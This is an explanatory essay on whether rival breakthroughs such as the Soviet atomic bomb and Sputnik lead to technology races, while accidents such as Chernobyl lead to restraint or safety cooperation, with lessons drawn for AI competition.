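# Rival breakthroughs and accidents as triggers of technology races or restraint, from nuclear history to AI

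## Two kinds of shock and the question they raise

In a technology race, rivals speed up or enlarge their work on a technology to match or beat one another. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and American buildups followed both events. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. By the end of September, governments had adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. The bomb and the satellite showed Americans what an adversary could do, whereas the explosion harmed both the Soviet Union's own people and its neighbours.

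The kind of shock may explain the kind of response. This matters now because companies and governments are competing over artificial intelligence (AI), and many people who work on AI policy expect that competition to bring large shocks. Some of them place their hopes in a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a greater future danger credible. But people use the phrase for very different events. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Sputnik as the warning shot that started the space race. Other writers apply the phrase to Chernobyl, which led to safety treaties. Because the term covers both, it does little to help predict whether the next event will lead to a race or to restraint.

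### Revelations, accidents and mixed shocks

A rival revelation is an event that shows one competitor that another has an unexpected capability, or has it sooner than expected. Suppose a baker learns that the shop across the road has bought an oven that bakes twice as many loaves an hour. Nobody has been harmed and her own oven works as well as before, but her position is worse because her trade depends on how she compares with that shop.

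An accident is an event in which a technology causes harm, or plainly escapes control, without anyone intending it. For example, if a gas boiler blows up in one flat and brings down the wall of the flat next door, every household in the block with the same model has reason to worry about its own boiler and its neighbours'.

A mixed shock reveals a rival's capability and also shows a danger common to all sides. If a fireworks maker's shed explodes, and competitors learn from the wreckage that he had been mixing a shell they thought nobody could make yet, they learn both that he is ahead of them and that the new mixture is dangerous to anyone who handles it. The boundaries between kinds of shock are not always sharp. A secret test may come to light only because it went wrong, and two governments may learn different things from the same event.

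### Racing, restraint and safety cooperation

Three responses to these shocks also need to be distinguished. Racing means speeding up or expanding development to match or beat a competitor. Restraint means slowing, capping or forgoing development or deployment, which a state can do alone. Safety cooperation means that two or more rivals share warnings, information or standards without limiting what any of them may build.

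Safety cooperation is distinct from restraint, even of a mild kind. The better known of the 1986 treaties is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, adopted at a special session on 24–26 September. Its obligations concern information, as the Centre for International Law's copy of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows. When an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety, the state responsible must "forthwith notify" the countries it may affect and give the accident's time, exact location and nature. It must then supply what it has on the cause, the make-up and quantity of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective steps it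 has taken or planned. For accidents outside the treaty's list of facilities and activities, states "may notify" others but need not. Any party can leave on a year's notice.

The treaty's seventeen articles do not limit how many reactors a state may build, of what design, or how fast. The treaty is useful because early warning lets people downwind take shelter, but it is evidence only of safety cooperation. To find out whether governments also built fewer reactors after Chernobyl, one has to look at their reactor programmes.

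Rivals can also race and cooperate on safety at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. Researchers who count agreements after a shock will therefore tend to find that it calmed the rivalry, though they might find the opposite if they counted weapons or budgets for the same years.

### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event, in political science, is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, trace the term to a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that three streams run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to recognise a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The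 politics stream consists of the public mood, interest groups and the party balance. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together, and Kingdon called the brief period in which advocates can join them a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress the role of "policy entrepreneurs", who spend time and money tying their favoured solution to a current problem. Most policy windows close without major change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had the chance to solve the last one.

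Both kinds of shock can create an opportunity for policy change. Under Thomas Birkland's definition, the usual one in disaster research, a potential focusing event must be sudden and fairly rare, become known to policy makers and the public almost simultaneously, and either cause harm or reveal "the possibility of future harms". Chernobyl qualifies because it caused harm, while Sputnik, which hurt nobody, qualifies because Americans could imagine a larger satellite carrying a warhead.

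Kingdon's account leaves open the direction of the response. It builds on an older theory of organisations that describes, in a passage quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". The solution waiting in the policy stream may be a draft treaty or an unfunded missile design. The theory of focusing events can therefore explain why governments acted after 1957 and after 1986, but it needs an addition to explain why they responded so differently.

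### The hypothesis

On the simplest account, states respond differently to the two kinds of shock because they learn different things about their position. When a rival reveals a breakthrough, a state learns that the rival is further ahead, or less far behind, than anyone had supposed. It can repair that relative loss by speeding up, without anyone's agreement. After an accident, a state learns of a danger it shares with its rivals. It can close its own reactors, but it can't close its neighbour's or keep out their fallout. On this view, revelations should lead to racing, and accidents should lead to some agreement between rivals.

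The half of the argument about revelations comes from the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) describes it as a situation in which policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. When one side speeds up to recover lost security, it makes the other less secure, and the other then has the same reason to speed up. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* links this to Jervis's spiral model and to his explanation of how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

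Jervis also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He argued that cooperation is more likely when a player who cooperates alone loses little, when exploiting the other side brings little gain, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual defection does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A revelation plausibly makes two of these conditions less favorable to cooperation, since holding back alone looks more dangerous and it becomes harder to believe that the rival is holding back. An accident plausibly makes one more favorable, because mutual defection looks more harmful. Jervis was writing about arms and war, and his argument applies only loosely to accidents, but it gives the hypothesis a mechanism that researchers can check.

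The hypothesis has a weak version, in which accidents lead to safety cooperation, and a strong version, in which they lead to restraint. People hoping for an AI warning shot generally want restraint, but the 1986 treaties support only the weak version. Agreeing to warn a neighbour does little to weaken a state's position in its competition with that neighbour, whereas agreeing to a cap may make it lose the lead. There is therefore no reason to assume that a shock large enough to produce a warning agreement will also produce a cap.

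### Rival explanations

Institutions and politics at the time may decide the response, whatever the kind of shock. In 1986 the IAEA already had experts and lawyers, and both Cold War blocs were members. Had a reactor like Chernobyl's exploded in 1950, seven years before the agency existed, neighbouring countries would have shared the danger just as much, but it is hard to see who would have drafted a treaty in five months. The same reasoning applies to arms buildups. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that events can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend but do not by themselves create new policies, so an arms programme that grew after a revelation may have been growing anyway. Birkland also notes that the Fukushima accident of 2011 reopened debates about nuclear power in the United States and Europe, and that different countries drew different conclusions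 from it, which should not have happened if the kind of shock alone determined the response.

This explanation and the simple hypothesis could both be true. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that the nature of the event and the make-up of the policy community both shaped what followed natural disasters and industrial accidents. The kind of shock could matter a good deal, but less than who was in office.

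Another possibility is that the response depends on whom or what people blame. After a disaster, the officials responsible have an interest in presenting it as unforeseeable, which, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, shifts the blame from human failing to chance. Their critics have an interest in calling it a policy failure that their own proposal would have prevented. Birkland argues that large events become symbols, to which participants attach whatever meaning suits their goals. A government that blames an accident on a rival's incompetence can conclude that its own programme is safe and should go faster, but if it blames the technology, the accident becomes an argument against its own programme. Blame can shape the response to revelations too, since officials who attribute a rival's success to spies will call for tighter secrecy, and those who attribute it to complacency will ask for money.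 If so, politicians partly construct the distinction between a relative loss and a shared danger afterwards, and it cannot be predicted from the event alone.

The most pessimistic view is that neither kind of shock produces lasting restraint. Part of the case for this view is the "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in 1972, in which alarm at a newly discovered problem fades as people realise what a solution would cost. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change without an accumulation of earlier experience, and that many of the laws passed after disasters do little more than give existing programmes extra money. They also give examples of lasting change, such as the Oil Pollution Act that the United States passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. But that law changed the safety rules for preventing and responding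 to spills, and the country did not give up oil.

The other part of the case is about incentives. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. A competitor deciding when to deploy compares the outcome of going first with the outcome of going second. If a failed system would ruin both sides alike, the ruin is part of both outcomes, so the comparison depends only on the prize for being first. Tan concludes that disasters short of extinction will not slow such a race, because they don't change that prize. The argument depends heavily on the premises that the runner-up gets close to nothing and that the rival will press ahead regardless. Tan allows that sharing the prize, or making developers liable for the harm, could change the outcome. Still, the argument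 identifies a gap in the simple hypothesis, because all sides can know they share a danger without any of them having a reason to stop first.

### Weapons and power stations

Any historical test of these explanations is confounded, because the famous revelations concerned weapons, or in Sputnik's case a rocket that might carry one, while the famous accident concerned civil power. The value of a weapon depends largely on what the other side has, whereas a power station produces the same electricity even if a neighbouring country builds a better one. States may race over weapons and cooperate over power stations after almost any shock. If so, the contrast between 1949 and 1986 reflects the technology and has little to do with whether the shock was a revelation or an accident.

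The notification treaty gives some support to this suspicion. Its compulsory list of facilities and activities covers reactors wherever they are, fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioisotope power supplies on spacecraft, but it does not name nuclear weapons. An accident with a warhead would ordinarily fall under the article that says states "may notify". Plutonium from a damaged warhead is as dangerous to people across the border as plutonium from a reactor, so shared danger alone was not enough to put weapons on the compulsory list.

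Choosing famous cases also biases the comparison. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention an event drew until its effects have played out. Sputnik and Chernobyl are well known partly because so much followed them, and a comparison confined to such cases leaves out the revelations that rivals ignored and the accidents that changed nothing. The cases that don't fit the pairing are more informative: accidents with weapons, surprises in civil technology, and shocks of either kind after which governments carried on as before. They matter especially for AI, because the same system may serve a company's customers and a country's armed forces, so neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power is an obvious precedent.

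## The Soviet bomb of 1949 and Sputnik in 1957

The claim that revelations lead to racing rests largely on how the United States responded to the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Much of the record of those responses is now public, so historians can trace how American officials went from surprise to decision.

### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb order

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American analysts had long expected a Soviet bomb, but most likely four years later. According to a history published by the CIA, its analysts forecast in 1946 that the bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and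 the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, adds that agents in the Soviet zone of Germany had reported details of the production of metallic calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal, but that the forecasters never took these reports into account.

Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret because they feared news of it would give Washington a reason to speed up. They did not know that the US Air Force had begun flying filters through the upper air to catch radioactive dust. In early September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive traces on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. This time, more flights and laboratory work confirmed the finding. On 9 September, the CIA's director gave President Harry Truman a cautious report whose leading hypothesis was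 an atomic explosion on the Asian continent (Burr 2019).

When Truman (1949) announced the Soviet atomic explosion on 23 September, he said that other nations' development of the bomb "was to be expected" and that the news underlined the need for international control of atomic energy. The first official response therefore treated the Soviet bomb as a shared danger.

Government officials argued about whether to build a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's bombs,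 asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on the hydrogen bomb on 30 October. Its members thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of them endorsed such an effort. Six of the eight who attended wrote that the United States should never build the bomb, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also condemned the weapon but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors because instruments already in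 use would probably detect a test.

At the start of the same report, the committee urged the commission to study new plants for making bomb material, not to dismiss projects merely because they were expensive, and to put more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield. Even the leading opponents of the hydrogen bomb therefore wanted faster work on other weapons.

The five commissioners then split three to two. The memorandum that Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent to Truman separates what they agreed on from what they disputed (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*). They agreed that Soviet scientists knew the main ideas and could probably build the hydrogen bomb about as fast as Americans could. They also agreed that, compared with making more fission bombs, hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase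 the area the United States could destroy in retaliation by 1956, and that if both countries went ahead, it "would intensify in a new way the arms race".

David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the programme. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about controls and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. Strauss answered the moral objection in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive), recalling that scientists had used similar language about the atomic bomb in 1941, before the country built it. Both sides saw the danger of a spiral, but Dean and Strauss, who expected one, thought it less dangerous than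 being without the weapon.

By January the dispute had reached the newspapers. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes a long *New York Times* article on 18 January and a call to proceed from the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 29 January. On 31 January, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had told the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the superbomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His order to Lilienthal the same day, in Truman's *President's Secretary's Files* (1950), was narrower than the headlines suggested. In it, he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department.

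In a second surprise days later, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to Moscow. A February 1950 press review in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes *Newsweek* as saying that the arrest ended Americans' belief that they still had a secure lead and time to manoeuvre. In March Truman gave the hydrogen bomb programme the highest urgency.

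The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, in August 1953, according to the CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, and the test surprised Washington again. The committee's majority had thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have such a weapon within a decade, and the commissioners' guess on this point was much better.

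Whether American restraint would have worked is still disputed. Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen weapons since 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had nevertheless been sound. The Soviet device of 1953 was much less powerful than the American one, and the Soviets tested a full-scale two-stage bomb only in late 1955. York thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. The two arguments are compatible, since restraint might have failed to stop the Soviet programme and still done the United States little harm. But Truman could not know that in January 1950, and his analysts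 had just been wrong by four years.

### The budget waited for Korea

On the day he gave the hydrogen bomb order, Truman also asked for a review of the country's aims and military plans. The terms of reference in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* tie that review to the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". *NSC 68*, drafted by a team under Paul Nitze of the State Department and finished in April 1950, considered continuing existing policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength, and recommended the build-up. Nitze argued that atomic weapons, added to large conventional forces, would let Moscow coerce other countries in peacetime because they would not dare to risk a war.

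NSC 68 contained no cost estimate, and Truman sent it back with a request for one. In May 1950 he still told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller than the current one. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Truman approved NSC 68 as policy in September, when American troops were already fighting.

The figures below show how different the timing was for spending and for warheads. The spending figures come from the federal government's historical budget tables, and the warhead counts come from its later declassifications.

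| Year | US defence spending, fiscal year (billions of dollars) | US nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 1949 | 13.2 | 170 |
| 1950 | 13.7 | 299 |
| 1951 | 23.6 | 438 |
| 1953 | 52.8 | 1,169 |
| 1957 | 45.4 | 5,543 |
| 1958 | 46.8 | 7,345 |
| 1959 | 49.0 | 12,298 |
| 1961 | 49.6 | 22,229 |

Fiscal year 1950 ended on 30 June, five days after North Korea invaded the South, so its total covers the first ten months after the Soviet test but almost none of the Korean War. Military spending that year was half a billion dollars higher than the year before, a rise of about 4 per cent. It almost quadrupled over the next three years, while the country was fighting in Korea. The increase from 1949 to 1953 therefore cannot all be credited to the Soviet bomb.

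The Soviet test and the Korean War were probably connected. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-sung's plan to invade, and quotes the historian Evgueni Bajanov, who judged that Stalin was by then more confident of the communist bloc's strength. If so, the test helped to bring about the war that led the United States to fund its buildup. But the money still followed an attack, and without the war the test might have produced only a hydrogen bomb project and a long memorandum, on a nearly flat budget.

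There is also evidence that the military wanted more bombs before the Soviet test. In a letter in the State Department's published records, Truman asked three officials to advise him on a proposed "sharp acceleration" in the output of bomb material and weapons. Arneson (1949), in *Tripartite Negotiations Chronology*, records that officials discussed the letter on 2 August, four weeks before the explosion. The stockpile more than tripled between the counts for 1948 and 1949, too soon for any decision made in autumn 1949 to have had much effect. Truman approved the expansion in October 1949, after the test had made it harder to refuse. News of the test therefore sped up a decision on fission bombs that was already in preparation, whereas the presidential order on the hydrogen bomb is difficult to imagine without that news.

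### Sputnik and the American reaction

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere, into orbit. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) gives an account of the American side of the episode that fits most of what is known. The account draws on minutes of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, and on work by historians of the space programme.

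Sputnik showed that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to put a satellite into orbit that was much heavier than the three-and-a-half-pound one the United States planned to launch. A rocket of that power could carry a nuclear warhead between continents, but the Soviets had announced such a missile thirty-eight days earlier. The launch did not show that they could hit a target with it, protect a warhead from the heat of re-entry, or build missiles in quantity. The satellite was crude. Its makers had built it in a month in order to be first, and it contained a radio transmitter, a battery that lasted three weeks and no scientific instruments.

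The launch also came as little surprise to the White House. The Soviet satellite team had announced its programme in August 1955, and the CIA predicted that year that the first country to launch a satellite would win "incalculable prestige". President Dwight Eisenhower still gave priority to long-range missiles, and assigned the satellite to a Navy research rocket although the Army could have launched one as early as 1956. He did this partly because the United States was secretly developing satellites to photograph Soviet territory, and he wanted a harmless scientific satellite to establish the legal principle that spacecraft may pass over other countries without permission, which Sputnik then did.

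Eisenhower told reporters that the Sputnik launch had not raised his apprehensions by "one iota". Much of the public agreed. In a Gallup poll of 11–14 October, only half of respondents said they were surprised that the Soviets had been first, and 61 per cent expected satellites to serve good purposes. The political analyst Samuel Lubell looked for panic in the following weeks and found none. Historians now largely believe that the hysteria of 1957 occurred among politicians and journalists, and that Eisenhower's own officials mistook it for the public mood.

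The alarm grew in November and December. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second Sputnik, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held public hearings on the country's preparedness, where official after official described how America had fallen behind. His aide George Reedy had told him that if Democrats handled the issue well, it would "blast the Republicans out of the water". In the first American attempt to launch a satellite, on 6 December, the rocket exploded in front of the press two seconds after lift-off. Scientists had warned of possible technical trouble, but Eisenhower had made it known that he would not accept another delay.

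By then Eisenhower was spending more than he thought the country needed to. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up existing missile programmes and admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion". In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for advanced military research, including at first much of the Pentagon's work on space. In July Eisenhower signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), although he had wanted to keep space inside the Defense Department, where he thought there would be less temptation to spend on spectacle. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly a billion dollars over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages.

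Total US defence spending rose only slightly after Sputnik, from $45.4 billion in fiscal 1957 to $49.0 billion in 1959, then fell to about $48 billion in 1960. The warhead stockpile more than doubled between 1957 and 1959, but largely because of reactors and enrichment plants that the government had ordered in the early 1950s. Sputnik changed what the United States spent money on, but under Eisenhower it changed total defence spending much less than the Korean War had.

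### The missile gap

Fear of Soviet missiles outlasted the alarm over the satellite. If the Soviets had a working intercontinental missile in August 1957, when the United States did not, they might have a large force by 1960. Intelligence forecasts of 1957 and 1958 allowed for as many as 500 in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the worry by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Democratic senators accused the administration of letting a "missile gap" open, and John F. Kennedy made the issue part of his 1960 presidential campaign.

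Those forecasts described what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow chose to build missiles as fast as possible, but Moscow had not chosen to do so. The R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, was a poor weapon because it was enormous, took hours to fuel with liquid oxygen before firing, and needed launch pads that were costly and easy to find. The Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for better designs.

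Eisenhower suspected that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the country since 1956 and had not found missiles in large numbers, but they had covered only part of it, and he could not cite the pictures in public without admitting to the flights. The first successful reconnaissance satellite returned its film in August 1960, with more coverage of Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American intelligence had used satellite pictures to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high. The United States already had several dozen, so the missile gap was in its favour.

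Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters within weeks of taking office that he saw no missile gap, but the administration continued the American buildup and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. In October 1961 his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, described in a speech how far ahead the United States was. Soviet leaders learned from it that Washington knew the size of their missile force. Many historians count this exposure among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. A large Soviet buildup followed later in the decade.

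After underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, analysts overestimated how soon it would have missiles. Barnhart notes that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can lead governments to overcorrect, and the embarrassment of 1949 may have made the forecasters of 1957 readier to believe in a fast Soviet programme. A government that sees a rival's test or launch learns accurately about one machine, but learns much less about how many the rival has or plans to build.

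### Insecurity and prestige

One explanation of both responses is the insecurity behind Jervis's security dilemma. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, which is roughly the position of two countries with nuclear bombers and missiles. If insecurity drives the response, we would expect a government to buy whatever repairs its military weakness, act quickly, keep the work secret if secrecy helps, and lose interest once it feels safe.

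Barnhart offers prestige as the alternative. By her definition, a state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone else admires some quality in it. Prestige depends on rank, so one country's gain is another's loss. A government racing for prestige should choose projects that are public, dramatic, hard to copy, and understandable to people without technical knowledge. Barnhart expects the leading state to hesitate at first, because such projects are expensive and the existing order suits it. Once a near equal threatens its standing in a field central to its reputation, she expects it to overspend.

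Insecurity explains the response to the Soviet bomb better than prestige does. Officials debated the hydrogen bomb for three months, largely in private, and the winning argument was about what would happen if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Foster, then acting defence secretary, made the same argument in a later memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, which said it would be disastrous for the Russians to have such weapons first. Moscow's wish to hide its test also supports this explanation, since a state seeking prestige would have wanted the world to know.

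The commissioners had accepted that hydrogen bombs might add little to the country's power to retaliate, which weakens the purely military case for them. Dean worried about the confidence of allies, and York reports that supporters of the programme warned that the United States would become a second-class power without it. These arguments are about standing, although allies' doubts about American strength are also a military problem.

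Prestige explains the American reaction much better in 1957, and the strongest evidence is the different responses to two Soviet achievements that year. In late August the Soviets announced an intercontinental missile, which bore directly on American security, but the international press took little notice. In October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, a harmless satellite that people could see through binoculars and hear on the radio, and by the end of the year Washington was in uproar. A government worried only about its safety should have reacted more strongly to the missile.

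Later spending also supports Barnhart. Eisenhower approved the Saturn rocket because he thought only a large booster would have a major psychological effect. The rocket was too big to be useful as a missile, and officials expected it to cost at least half a billion dollars. In 1961 Kennedy asked his advisers for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". They proposed the Moon landing, and space spending peaked at more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. In 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets there justified the expense.

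Barnhart chose the space race because it suits her theory, and she says little about Soviet motives. Domestic politics is hard to separate from prestige. Johnson and Kennedy wanted to win elections and might have exploited any visible failure, regardless of foreign opinion. But foreign opinion did shift. In 1960 US Information Agency surveys, 59 per cent of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and 18 per cent expected the United States to. The missile programmes had a security purpose throughout, so prestige explains NASA and Apollo far better than it explains Minuteman.

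Races driven by fear and races driven by prestige call for different remedies. A government that races out of fear may slow down when it learns that its rival is weaker than it thought. Eisenhower knew from the start that the Soviet Union was weaker than it seemed, but this did not satisfy his critics, who cared about who was first. A race for prestige may, however, be fairly harmless. Barnhart suggests that states may compete for standing through projects that threaten nobody, and a Moon landing is safer for everyone than a missile buildup. Her theory also predicts that a breakthrough will start such a race only if ordinary people can see and understand it. Writing in 2022, she thought that advances in AI had mostly been too obscure and that the United States had not yet had its AI "Sputnik moment". Three years later, commentators gave that label to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

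### What the two shocks shared

Insecurity and prestige both depend on a particular adversary. Americans knew that the Soviet Union had caught up with them in 1949 and overtaken them in 1957, and they already regarded it as hostile. A British satellite in October 1957 would have demonstrated the same physics, but it is hard to believe that it would have led to Senate hearings on preparedness.

Americans could also measure the lead, or thought they could. Analysts expressed the lost nuclear monopoly in years, and newspapers could compare Sputnik's 184 pounds with the three and a half pounds of the American Vanguard satellite. Such numbers gave officials a target and gave their opponents a way to show that the government had missed it. They could have this effect even when they were wrong, as the missile gap showed. Kennedy complained that the United States had launched two or three times as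 many satellites as the Soviets, yet nobody believed it was ahead.

In each case the president could order a response without asking anyone abroad. Truman instructed Lilienthal by letter, and NASA opened within a year of Sputnik. The proposals for cooperation needed Moscow's consent, and they went nowhere at the time. The United States never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes, but the Soviets wanted to link the question to American bases overseas. The two governments signed a treaty on space nine years later. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not restrict missiles.

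## Chernobyl and other reactor accidents

Within three weeks of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet leader asked for an international agreement, and within five months governments had adopted two conventions. Proposals for cooperation after the Soviet bomb and Sputnik had made no progress for years. The quick response to Chernobyl is the best evidence that accidents lead rivals to cooperate. How strong that evidence is depends on what the governments promised, and on why they promised nothing comparable after two other reactor accidents.

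### From the explosion to the Vienna meeting

Early on 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running a test at low power with several safety systems switched off. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry off the heat. The design was unstable at low power because the power rose as more water turned to steam, which boiled more water. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, graphite tips on the control rods briefly raised the power further. The surge blew the reactor apart and started a fire that burned for about ten days.

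Early reports to Moscow greatly understated the accident. According to a diary entry in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the National Security Archive's collection of Soviet and American documents, the plant's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor was undamaged. The energy ministry advised that nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat. Officials soon learned that the accident was worse and ordered an evacuation, but they did not warn other countries.

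On 28 April workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and Swedish experts worked out that it came from a Soviet reactor. Even the CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden, according to a memorandum described in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). Soviet television then broadcast a four-sentence announcement that an accident had damaged a reactor. The announcement, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, did not mention radiation.

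How much of this was concealment is still disputed. Gorbachev (2006) wrote that the leadership hid nothing and "simply had no information for a day and a half". Ignorance may explain the first two days but not what followed. On 12 May the Politburo group managing the disaster recorded 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Two days later Gorbachev told television viewers that 299 people were in hospital with radiation illness (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings*, 1986). His number was fairly close to the secret figure for radiation sickness, but the much larger total stayed in the Politburo's files until Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament, copied them in 1991.

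The leadership also learned early that the reactor's design was partly at fault. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who led the official investigation, called the operators' mistakes the main cause but also reported serious design flaws. He wanted the country to stop building RBMKs. On 25 August, Soviet scientists began presenting their findings to experts at the IAEA in Vienna. Western specialists had expected evasion but heard a detailed reconstruction of the accident, which still put most of the blame on the operators. The agency's advisers accepted much of that account at first and did not give the design far more weight until 1992.

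### What the two conventions require

By the time of the Vienna meeting, governments had largely settled what they wanted. In May, the leaders of seven industrialised countries had called for wider IAEA guidelines on sharing information. Gorbachev made four proposals in a television address, according to the American embassy's summary in the Reagan Library's *Chernobyl' Update* (1986). The first was an international regime for safe nuclear energy that would include notification of reactor accidents. The White House spokesman replied the same day that the administration strongly supported prompt reporting (Speakes, 1986, *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*).

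The proposed agreement, which would require every country to report nuclear accidents, suited Gorbachev. Other governments were angry that Moscow had kept silent about Chernobyl, and the agreement would let him attribute that silence to a gap in international law rather than a Soviet failure. In a letter to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, Gorbachev (1986) counted 152 accidents with radioactive leaks at power stations around the world and listed an early-warning system first among the measures needed.

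In the years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. In September 1986 governments turned these guidelines into binding law.

The first convention requires a state where an accident happens to notify its neighbours, but lets that state decide whether the release could matter for their safety. The Centre for International Law's text of the convention sets no radiation level at which the duty begins. Each party must keep a contact point open at all times, but the convention provides no inspectors and no penalty for failing to notify. Unresolved disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. The five recognised nuclear powers also said that they would report accidents with nuclear weapons, which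 the convention does not oblige them to do. The convention came into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after three states had consented to it.

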